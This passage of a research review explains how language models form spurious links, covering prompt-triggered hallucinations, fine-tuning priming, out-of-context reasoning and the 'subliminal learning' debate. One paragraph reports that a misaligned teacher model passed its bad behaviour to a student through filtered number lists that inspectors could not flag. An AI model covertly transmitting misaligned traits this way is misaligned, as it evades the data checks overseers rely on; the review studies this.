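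In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed an unrelated fact before each of a set of factual questions. When asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, Llama 3 8B answered "French", but after a sentence about the Honda Civic it answered "Japanese". Across 39 types of question, adding an irrelevant fact changed 38.3% of the model's answers. Accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the changes.

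The researchers examined 500 cases in which the added fact had brought a new answer into the model's top three. In 71% of them, the new answer was of the kind the question required and reflected a recognisable property of the irrelevant item. For example, Honda is Japanese and the question requires a language, so the new answer is "Japanese".

They also followed the answer through the layers by comparing each hidden state with the unembedding vectors. In cases like the Honda example, the general word "languages" scored highest in earlier layers, and particular languages overtook it in later layers. Information from the irrelevant fact began to reach the end of the prompt at layer 17. The researchers took 1,000 cases where the irrelevant fact had determined the answer and stopped the final token from attending to that fact at layers 17 and 24. In 465 of these cases, the answer changed to one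 based on the question. Blocking attention at these two layers lowered the probability of the misleading answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for two random layers.

In these errors, the model uses a fact about one item to answer a question about another. They don't look like accidental overlap, because the link between Honda and Japan is real and the model learned it correctly. The pattern resembles the imperfect selector that Ravfogel and colleagues observed in small networks, except that their networks mostly confused facts about the same person.

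A similar mistake could produce the school bus driver answer. However, Cheng and colleagues did not test such prompts, and their explanation does not account for 29% of the examined answers.

### Tracing a false answer to the prompt and the training data

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, started from false answers and searched for the parts of the prompt that triggered them. In one example that closely resembles leakage, adding that a singer "never watched the Lion King" made the language model Olmo-7B more likely to identify the singer as Elton John, who composed songs for that film.

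They call a selection of tokens from the prompt a subsequence if it keeps their order, even if the tokens aren't next to each other. The association between a subsequence $s$ and a false answer $o$ is

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ in output} \mid s \text{ in prompt})}{P(o \text{ in output})}.$$

If the answer is eight times as likely when the subsequence is present, the score is $\log 8$. The method estimates the score by making 512 variants of the prompt, randomly replacing tokens with others that have similar embeddings, and recording which variants still produce the false answer. It starts with single tokens and extends them one token at a time, keeping the 20 highest-scoring subsequences at each step.

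For example, the prompt "Is 10463 a prime number?" produced the answer no, with the factorisation 103 × 101. But 10463 is prime, and 103 × 101 is 10403. The method traced the error to the tokens "104", "63" and "prime". These tokens were enough to produce the same factorisation without the original question, in response to a sentence that called 10463 the "prime defendant" in a trial of numerical anomalies.

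To test the method more broadly, Sun and colleagues took subsequences half as long as the original prompts and filled the gaps with random tokens or with text from other language models. They measured how often the false answer returned, averaging over seven kinds of task:

| Model | Subsequence tracing | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 46.5% | 19.8% |
| Olmo-7B | 42.5% | 27.5% |

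The traced tokens are clearly better triggers than those chosen by older methods. But the comparison favours the new method because it searches for tokens that work across many contexts, whereas the older methods explain one prompt at a time. The researchers also selected the prompts with the most frequently repeated errors, so the rates don't apply to hallucinations in general.

The scoring can be generous too. In one case, a model wrongly listed Neptune among the planets whose names contain a certain letter. A later response counted as reproducing the error because it included Neptune in a list of seven of the eight planets.

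Olmo's developers have published its training data, so Sun and colleagues could check whether these associations come from it. They measured what share of the training documents containing a trigger also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. This is the most direct evidence from these prompting studies that training statistics create false links, but part of the correlation may reflect differences between kinds of task. Removing the relevant documents and retraining the model would test whether they cause the false links.

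### Telling learned links from accidental ones

Sun and colleagues' theory does not help to separate learned associations from accidental overlap, because it largely assumes the overlap away. They prove that a transformer can give every subsequence a nearly orthogonal vector and link it to possible outputs through a weight matrix, much like an associative memory. They then treat the associations as independent, so that the scores simply add up:

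$$\log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(o) + \sum_s \Psi(o, s).$$

Real subsequences can't all be independent, since any prompt containing "Lion King" also contains "Lion". The proof shows only that such a network could exist, so a trained model may still have interference that the theory leaves out.

The Leak-Rate has a different limitation, because it counts an answer as leakage only if an embedding model, itself trained on text, rates the answer as similar to the concept. If an accidental overlap made "koalas" raise the probability of "lasagne", the metric would probably not detect it. Researchers also choose concepts with strong, familiar associations, such as koalas with eucalyptus. The tests therefore mostly find links that reflect training statistics, which is not evidence that accidental links are rare.

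When a test finds a link, the answers alone don't show what caused it. Text about school buses often mentions yellow, so a model could have learned the connection directly, but it would give the same answer if its vectors for the two happened to overlap. Prompting also finds only links the model already has, whereas fine-tuning can create new ones.

To find accidental links, researchers would have to compare a model's full range of answers after "koalas" with its answers after many other animals, without deciding in advance which answers are related. If a link from "koalas" to "lasagne" is accidental, it should usually disappear in a second model trained on the same text from a different random start.

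## Fine-tuning tests of new facts spreading to unrelated questions

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new text, which lets researchers create a link themselves. They train the model on a fact it has never seen and compare its answers to other questions before and after the training.

### Teaching a model that joy is vermilion

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained language models on one strange text at a time. (They are a different team from the Sun and colleagues who traced false answers to parts of the prompt.) One text about hurricanes ends by claiming that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also began to describe sand and human skin as vermilion.

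The team calls this effect priming. To measure it, they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 texts, each with one of 12 keywords in its last sentence: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from plain facts through tall stories and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. The team did a separate training run for each text, using it to replace one of the eight examples in every batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The other examples came from an ordinary instruction dataset or Wikipedia.

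The researchers then gave the model test prompts on the keyword's theme. The priming score is the average factor by which training raised the keyword's probability:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt}_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt}_j)}\right].$$

Users may not notice any change even when the score is high. If the keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never write the word. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled text from the model and found that the keyword appeared more often when scores were higher. It sometimes replaced an answer to which the model had assigned a fairly high probability, such as grey for the colour of sand.

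### Which texts spread

The team measured eight properties of each text before training, including its length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword given the preceding text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, which are now several generations old.

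The way the score is defined did not create this pattern. All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test prompts and starting model, so their scores have the same denominator and can differ only because of what happened in training.

Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the test prompts were about a different theme, such as jobs or countries after a text about a colour. If priming arose because the vectors for unrelated things, such as joy and polluted water, happened to lie close together, the model should not be especially likely to answer "vermilion" to questions about colour.

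Three presentations of a text, one every 20 batches, were enough for the relationship between keyword probability and priming to appear. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it. When they trained on two texts with different themes at once, each text caused as much priming as it did alone.

One possible explanation is that a surprising text requires a larger change to the model. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 increases its natural logarithm by 11.5, compared with 2.3 when the starting point is 0.1. If a fixed share of every change carries over to similar prompts, surprising texts will affect those prompts more. In PaLM 2, the texts that the model memorised fastest in the first five training steps also spread to other prompts fastest, as this explanation predicts. But memorisation and priming did not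 rise together in Llama or Gemma, and the team could not identify the mechanism.

### Two ways to limit the spread

If a low keyword probability causes priming, raising that probability should reduce priming. The team tested this with a rewriting method called stepping stones. In one text, ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate word, so the keyword is more probable when the model reaches it.

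The other remedy changes the weights. After training on a text, the researchers undid the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. Both remedies largely preserved the model's memory of the text itself. The median reductions in the priming score were:

| Remedy | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Undoing the largest weight changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

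The figures for stepping stones may be too favourable. The team applied the method to the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, and some of those probably scored high partly by chance. Simple rewording reduced priming less, however, so chance does not explain the whole improvement. More seriously, the score counts only the keyword. A model trained on the rewritten text might describe polluted water as red-orange, which the score would not measure.

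The result for the weights is more surprising, because researchers who prune weight changes normally keep the largest ones. When the team kept only the largest 15%, the model retained both the text and the priming. The changes therefore seem to store the text redundantly, while the largest ones seem to cause most of the priming. The team discovered by accident that discarding the largest changes helps, and cannot explain why. The result still suggests that a model can learn a strange fact without applying it to unrelated questions.

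### Shared wording and overlapping names

The test prompts about colour share both a theme and words with the text about joy, since both contain "the color". Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that shared wording matters more than shared meaning. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study, and taught the model Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about some of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in which one kind of fact, such as the subject of study, concerned only people it had never seen.

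Accuracy fell by more than half on questions of the same kind about people the model had already learned about. It fell less on other kinds of questions and on real questions based on Wikidata. The fine-tuned models attended less to the person's name, and this decline was associated with the rise in errors. When Dang and colleagues varied the wording of the tasks, errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored attention to the names and reduced the errors.

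This could explain the vermilion result without any link between joy and polluted water. A model that responds strongly to "The color of" and only weakly to "polluted water" would give similar answers about water and sand. This is a conjecture, because Dang and colleagues did not test the DeepMind texts, but it fits how the effect concentrates on one theme and also jumps to apparently arbitrary objects.

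Overlap between the items themselves can also matter. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained no new facts. Training only the attention layers also avoided the fall, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

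The researchers considered three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, the new facts might use up its capacity, or they might interfere with facts about similar items. To distinguish between these, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names made from parts of real city names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets perfectly. With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on the known facts by 39 points, while random identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points, however many facts were added. If the new facts had used up the model's capacity, both sets should have been harmful.

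They also mixed random pieces into the city-like names to produce intermediate cases. With 10,000 new facts of each type, the results were:

| Invented names | Mean cosine with real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

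Kaplan and colleagues explain this with an associative memory. Suppose that the model learns a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$. For a stored item with key $k_h$, one small training step changes the score of answer $y$ by

$$\eta \; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u}) \times (k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_h),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are unembedding vectors, and $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two places' keys.

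According to this theory, forgetting should increase with the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the stored item. But the cosines in the table cannot be those overlaps. A million random identifiers with a mean cosine of 0.45 would give a product of at least 200,000, while 10,000 city-like names could give at most 10,000, yet the city-like names caused more forgetting. The hidden states probably share a large component that has little to do with the places. Researchers had to subtract such a component in the experiments on combining concepts. The table doesn't confirm the formula, but it is still good evidence that similarity to known items matters.

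Self-distillation reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2. It penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights was much less effective, which suggests that the damage depends more on which outputs change than on how far the weights move.

### Tests on 2026 models

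*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* tests four newer models, including three Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The researchers built a network of about 430,000 facts in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or other item. They fine-tuned each model on false versions of facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, then tested it on facts up to five links away that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

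Errors appeared at every distance. They were more common among facts whose answer was a well-connected item, and updating such facts generally did more damage elsewhere. The smallest model was the most resistant, which is the opposite of what we would expect if errors came from having too few dimensions. But the researchers used the same training settings for every model, and those settings may have affected the larger models more.

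Similar names explain only a few of the errors, because the edited item and the tested item had nearly identical names in less than 1% of pairs. In those pairs, 64% of the correct answers became wrong, compared with about 35% when the names had little in common. This is consistent with the result for invented cities, because names with very different spellings can still have similar hidden states.

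These experiments do not directly repeat the vermilion test, because they count any wrong answer as an error and so do not show whether "Lyon" itself began to appear in answers to other questions. Two facts five links apart in a network with well-connected items such as countries may also have nothing meaningful in common, so some of the errors could reflect general damage from fine-tuning. The researchers checked for this with 50 unrelated questions, a small sample for detecting modest damage.

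### Inferring a programming language from a city

A model can also give a false answer that no training text contained. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) credits Lukas Berglund and colleagues with introducing the term out-of-context reasoning in 2023. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the prompt did not mention the language.

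Huang and colleagues, whose model correctly inferred that Raul codes in Java, tested whether the same ability also produces false inferences. They divided 100 invented people into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group had the same pair of attributes, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training data gave the first attribute for all 20 people but the second for only four. The researchers then asked the model about the second attribute of the other 16.

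Only the pairing of cities with their languages, one of the five tested, matched real knowledge. The others paired cities with the wrong languages, countries of birth with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with types of music. The score is the average rank, among ten candidates, of the answer that fits the pattern, with 0 for first place. Five of the candidates are the wrong kind of answer, such as countries when the question is about a programming language. A model that ranked those five last and the others at random would average 2.

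| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

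In 17 of the 20 tests with arbitrary pairings, the models did better than a guess of this kind. Four examples per group were enough for them to extend the pattern to people whose second attribute they had never seen. The true pairing was much easier than the arbitrary ones, presumably because the models had already learned that people in Paris speak French.

Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best rank, so the table shows the strongest effect they found rather than the typical one. In another test, with 500 real people, they randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Guessing among the sports would give an average rank of 4.5, and the five models scored between 0.68 and 3.30. The result for Llama 3 8B, 2.29, is uninformative because its standard error was 4.26.

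### Why gradient descent fills in the missing fact

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. It learned about 80 people in 20 groups of four, but the training data gave the second attribute for only one person per group. Two matrices in the attention layer, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, determine how each input token affects the score of each answer. Together they act as the matrix $W = W_O W_V^{\top}$. The researchers trained one version with the two matrices separate and another with them merged into $W$.

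Both versions can represent the same functions and learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices gave the other 60 people the attribute that fitted the pattern.

The difference comes from which solution gradient descent prefers. After a network has fitted its training data, further training keeps enlarging its weights. The direction in which they grow tends towards one that separates right answers from wrong ones with the smallest possible weights. For the merged version, the size of the weights is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $W$. With two matrices, training instead favours a small total for the squared entries of $W_O$ and $W_V$. For a given product $W$, the smallest possible value of half that total is the nuclear norm:

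$$\|W\|_* = \min_{W_O W_V^{\top} = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_O\|_F^2 + \|W_V\|_F^2\right).$$

A two-by-two matrix shows why the choice of norm matters. Suppose that Ann lives in Paris and codes in Java, while the training data include only that Raul lives in Paris:

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | $x$ |

For any two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Here the determinant is $x - 1$, so for $x$ between 0 and 1,

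$$\|W\|_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2(1 - x)} = \sqrt{4 + (1 - x)^2}.$$

The nuclear norm falls from $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, then rises as $x + 1$. A network that minimises it therefore sets the missing entry to 1 and predicts that Raul codes in Java. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so a network that minimises that norm leaves the entry at 0.

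Treating the two separate matrices as lists of vectors gives the same result. Each person and each answer has a vector, and the score for a pair includes their dot product. Ann's vector has to point towards both Paris and Java, so it is efficient for those two answers to share a direction. Training on Raul's home then moves his vector in that shared direction, which also raises his score for Java. The answers' vectors overlap because of the facts being stored, as with people who share attributes in geometric storage. In the merged version, each pair of person and answer has its own entry in $W$, and nothing connects Raul's entry for Java to his entry for Paris.

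The example illustrates the theorem but is much simpler. The actual theorem does not fix any entries. It requires the right answer to each training question to outscore every wrong answer by at least 1, and finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that satisfies this. If each group has $m_{\text{train}}$ people with both attributes and $m_{\text{test}}$ people with only the first, the answer that fits the pattern then wins by at least

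$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\; 1\right)$$

on the unseen questions, given some technical conditions. With one complete person and three incomplete ones per group, this is 0.58. The minimum Frobenius norm gives a lead of exactly 0 over the other possible second attributes, so with 20 of them the merged version can do no better than guess among 20. Huang and colleagues prove only that gradient descent approaches a point that satisfies the usual conditions for a minimum. That it reaches the true minimum when there are more than two answers is still a conjecture.

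The tendency also depends on the task. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), it was not enough for the model to answer harder questions that chain two facts, but smaller starting weights or weight decay largely restored correct answers. Weight decay's effect makes sense because it directly penalises the squared entries that the nuclear norm measures.

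### Useful inferences and false ones

The small transformer is the clearest evidence that a network can form a false link even when it has enough dimensions. Its vectors had 128 entries, more than its number of tokens, so each token had its own dimension and no two input vectors overlapped. The link between Raul and Java came entirely from the training data and how gradient descent generalized from it, so a wider model would not remove it.

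Whether such a link is false depends on facts outside the training data. If the second column of the table were "Speaks French", the mathematics would be the same, but the inference would be sensible. Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, makes the same argument for whole sentences. A model learns which word follows some combinations of earlier words, and must still produce a word for all the others. Some of these completions will be true and others false, but nothing in the model distinguishes them.

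Wong trained tiny transformers on three-word sentences and counted the unseen sentences that they predicted with at least 95% probability. There were often 5 to 20 of these per training sentence. Smaller models produced more, but even the largest produced over ten per training sentence. Wong concludes that a low-rank model encourages such completions but is not necessary for them. The experiments only weakly support the claim that low rank is unnecessary, because the largest models still had at most ten dimensions for 44 tokens. The small transformer of Huang and colleagues is a better test because it had more dimensions than it needed.

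The evidence is less direct for large language models. The fine-tuning results fit the theory, but large models also have MLP layers, many attention layers and knowledge from pretraining, any of which could help complete the pattern. The theory also doesn't obviously explain the vermilion result. That experiment taught the model a single association, so there was no group of similar examples to extend, and shared wording seems a more likely cause.

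A model's confidence does not reliably show which of its inferences are false. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that stronger spurious correlations, such as one between surnames and nationalities, led models to give false answers with high confidence. Methods that look for signs of error in a model's internal states failed to identify these answers, and training the model to refuse uncertain questions did not prevent them. Wong suggests adding training examples that mark unsupported combinations as unsupported, but warns that this could also suppress useful inferences. For Raul, adding examples of Parisians who code in other languages would be more targeted, because it would break the pattern without discouraging the model from inferring that he speaks French.

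## The dispute over links between animal names and numbers

Fine-tuning can also transmit a preference that the training text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this copy about its favourite animal, it named owls substantially more often than it had before fine-tuning. They call the model that wrote the numbers the teacher, the fine-tuned copy the student, and the effect subliminal learning.

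The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its bad behaviour through number lists even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They read many of the lists and prompted language models to search for the hidden trait, but could not reliably find it either way.

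Transfer depended on the student's starting weights. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. The lists therefore seem to contain patterns specific to one model, rather than a coded reference to owls that any model could learn from.

### Why shared starting weights help

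Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs for some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The dot product of this movement with $\Delta$ is

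$$\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The input can be anything, even random noise. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) shows this with small networks that have ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned, from noise alone, to match the teacher's three extra outputs. The student still classified 54.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the teacher trained with a much higher learning rate, it still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student did no better than chance. The teacher's weights had probably moved too far from the shared starting point for the approximation to hold.

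Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the effect to the layers that the two sets of outputs share. To a first approximation, a training step that matches the extra outputs also moves the digit scores towards the right answer or leaves them unchanged. Consistent with this, Chauhan and Shah found that the student's accuracy fell from 42% to 15% when they froze its first layer, but only to 38% when they froze its last.

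However, the theorem does not explain the owl result. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* points out that a teacher with an instruction in its prompt has exactly the same weights as the student, so $\Delta$ is zero. The theorem also does not explain why some preferences transfer and others don't.

### How output vectors could link "owl" and "087"

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that accidental overlaps in the unembedding connect animals with numbers. They call the shortage of dimensions for output tokens the softmax bottleneck. They call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of either one also raises the probability of the other. In their account, a teacher model with a preference for owls writes "087" slightly too often because "087" overlaps with "owl". The student model learns to write "087" more often, which also raises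 the probability of "owl".

A model with two dimensions and three tokens shows how this could work. Before the instruction to love owls, the hidden state is $(0, 2)$. The instruction adds the vector for "owl", which gives $(1, 2)$:

| Token | Output vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| 087 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 412 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.0 |

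The two numbers were equally likely before, but the score for "087" is now 1.2 higher, so the teacher writes it $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times as often as "412". A student that learns from these lists must also score "087" 1.2 higher than "412". The smallest change to its hidden state that does so is $(1, 0)$, which is the vector for "owl". If the same change occurs when someone asks about animals, the odds of "owl" against a token with an unchanged score rise by a factor of 2.7.

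The effect on any one number would be much weaker in a real model. With 1,000 number tokens and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between "owl" and any number would be about 0.06. An instruction that raised the score of "owl" by 5 would raise the closest number's score by about 0.3, making that number roughly a third more likely relative to one with no overlap. Zur and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because the student sees around 30,000 numbers.

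To find entangled numbers, the researchers told a model to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number tokens with the highest probability. They then reversed the test, telling Qwen2.5 7B to love one of these numbers. Telling it to love "087" moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers, and telling it to love "23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. The reversed test worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for seven of the 18. Both worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in lists from that animal's teacher than in lists from other teachers.

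These results show a link in the model's behaviour, but they do not show that overlapping output vectors cause it. When the instruction names "087", the number is part of the model's input, so every layer can affect the response. Some of the links may not be accidental. The snowy owl is on plate 121 of a famous nineteenth-century book of American birds, so a model could have learned to connect owls with that number from text.

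Zur and colleagues also tried to block the effect by preventing the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that unlikely tokens contribute to the transfer but do not fully explain it.

### Objections to token entanglement

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so an instruction that raised every number's score equally would not change which numbers the teacher writes. In Llama 3.2 1B, most of the change seems to be shared across numbers in this way. The scores of the most affected numbers rose by about 9 when the model was told to love peacocks, while for octopuses even the largest change was slightly negative. For each animal, the changes formed a single bell-shaped distribution, and the supposedly entangled numbers were its upper tail. Any collection of 1,000 numbers has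 an upper tail, so picking the highest ones does not show that they have a special connection to the animal. The smaller differences between numbers could still carry a signal, but the raw increases greatly exaggerate it.

Another objection concerns how researchers measure the effect. Chauhan (2025), in *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, tested 56 animals and found that prompting with a number raised the animal's probability for 52 of them. The largest increase was for hamsters, by a factor of 3,363. The cosine between the output vectors barely correlated with the size of the effect (0.069). Chauhan attributes 78% of the variation to frequency bias, meaning that rare words start with tiny probabilities and so produce huge ratios. That percentage cannot be right as stated, because the full five-factor model explained only 73%. It seems to come from a regression coefficient of −0.783, which is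 not a share of the variation.

Chauhan and Shah corrected the analysis. If an animal's probability is $Q$ before the prompt and $P$ after it, the usual measure of the effect is

$$\log\frac{P}{Q} = \log P - \log Q.$$

Comparing $\log(P/Q)$ with $\log Q$ tends to produce a negative relationship even if $P$ and $Q$ are unrelated, because $\log(P/Q)$ contains $-\log Q$. Baseline probability explained 69.9% of the variation in the ratio but only 9.3% of the variation in the absolute increase $P - Q$. Using the absolute increase makes the hamster result much less impressive, but the link remains, since a rise from 1% to 90% for "cat" is large by either measure.

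They also compared two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Number prompts raised the animal's probability for 18 of 20 animals in the version trained to follow instructions, but for only one of 20 in the base version. The similarities between output vectors were nearly the same in both versions (correlation 0.979), so these overlaps cannot produce the effect on their own. They could still be necessary for it, because a base model may not treat "You love the number 23" as an instruction.

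The most direct objection is that subliminal learning persisted when Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained the student only on tokens that were not entangled, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Schrodi's team located the signal in divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. When they excluded these positions from training, the transfer disappeared.

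This rules out an explanation based on a few special numbers, but not every explanation based on geometry. If the overlaps are random, loving owls would slightly change the score of every number. The statistical evidence each number provides grows with the square of the change in its score. Of 1,000 numbers, the ten with the largest positive overlaps would provide only about 7% of the evidence, and a student could learn the preference from the other 990.

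Shuffling the numbers within or between the teacher's answers drastically reduces the transfer, even though every number remains as common as before. This is hard to explain by frequency alone, so the student must learn mainly from which numbers follow which context. Overlapping output vectors could still contribute at each position, but the preference would have to change the teacher's predictions differently depending on the preceding numbers.

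### Learning a steering vector

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed addition to its hidden state that produces the preference. They first measured how an instruction to love cats changes the teacher's hidden state $h$, averaged over many number prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{cats}}(x) - h_{\text{neutral}}(x)\big].$$

They measured the change from fine-tuning the student in the same way, using a neutral instruction before and after training, and called it $v_{\text{student}}$. As training went on, $v_{\text{student}}$ pointed increasingly in the direction of $v_{\text{teacher}}$. For a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine stayed at about 0.1.

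Interventions suggest that these vectors cause most of the transfer. When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's hidden states while it wrote numbers, its student acquired almost none of the preference, although the instruction to love cats was still in the teacher's prompt. When they added the vector to a teacher without that instruction, its numbers transmitted the preference. In the trained student, undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the effect.

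This account explains why some preferences fail to transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5 7B, the effect of steering the original model correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference after training. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor the number lists had any effect. Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, but the vectors had no recognisable meaning and produced no visible preference.

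It also suggests why the student usually has to start from the same model as the teacher. A steering vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Filtering removes the text about cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also makes it prefer cats. In another model, the vector for cats would change the numbers differently. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring whether a model predicts a text better when steered with its own vector for the relevant trait. Steering generally helped when the same model had written the text. When they steered OLMo 3 7B, it became worse at predicting numbers from Qwen2.5 7B.

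The account explains the student's broad change in behaviour better than a link between two tokens does. A student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, whereas a simple increase in the score of "cat" should make that answer more likely. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number lists as the text encoder of an image generator, which then drew the student's preferred animal more often. A constant component of the student's change accounted for much of the shift in the image representations. An image generator uses the encoder's internal vectors rather than its word scores, so a link between output vectors cannot directly explain this result.

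However, a steering vector does not explain why a preference for cats should change numbers. The cause could be overlap in the unembedding, overlap between features in earlier layers, or something the model learned from text. Blank and colleagues also accept that the vector does not account for the whole effect. Transfer was much weaker in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen2.5 7B, and the Qwen results were less clear when they trained it for ten passes over the data instead of two.

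### Low-rank fine-tuning and regularisation

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

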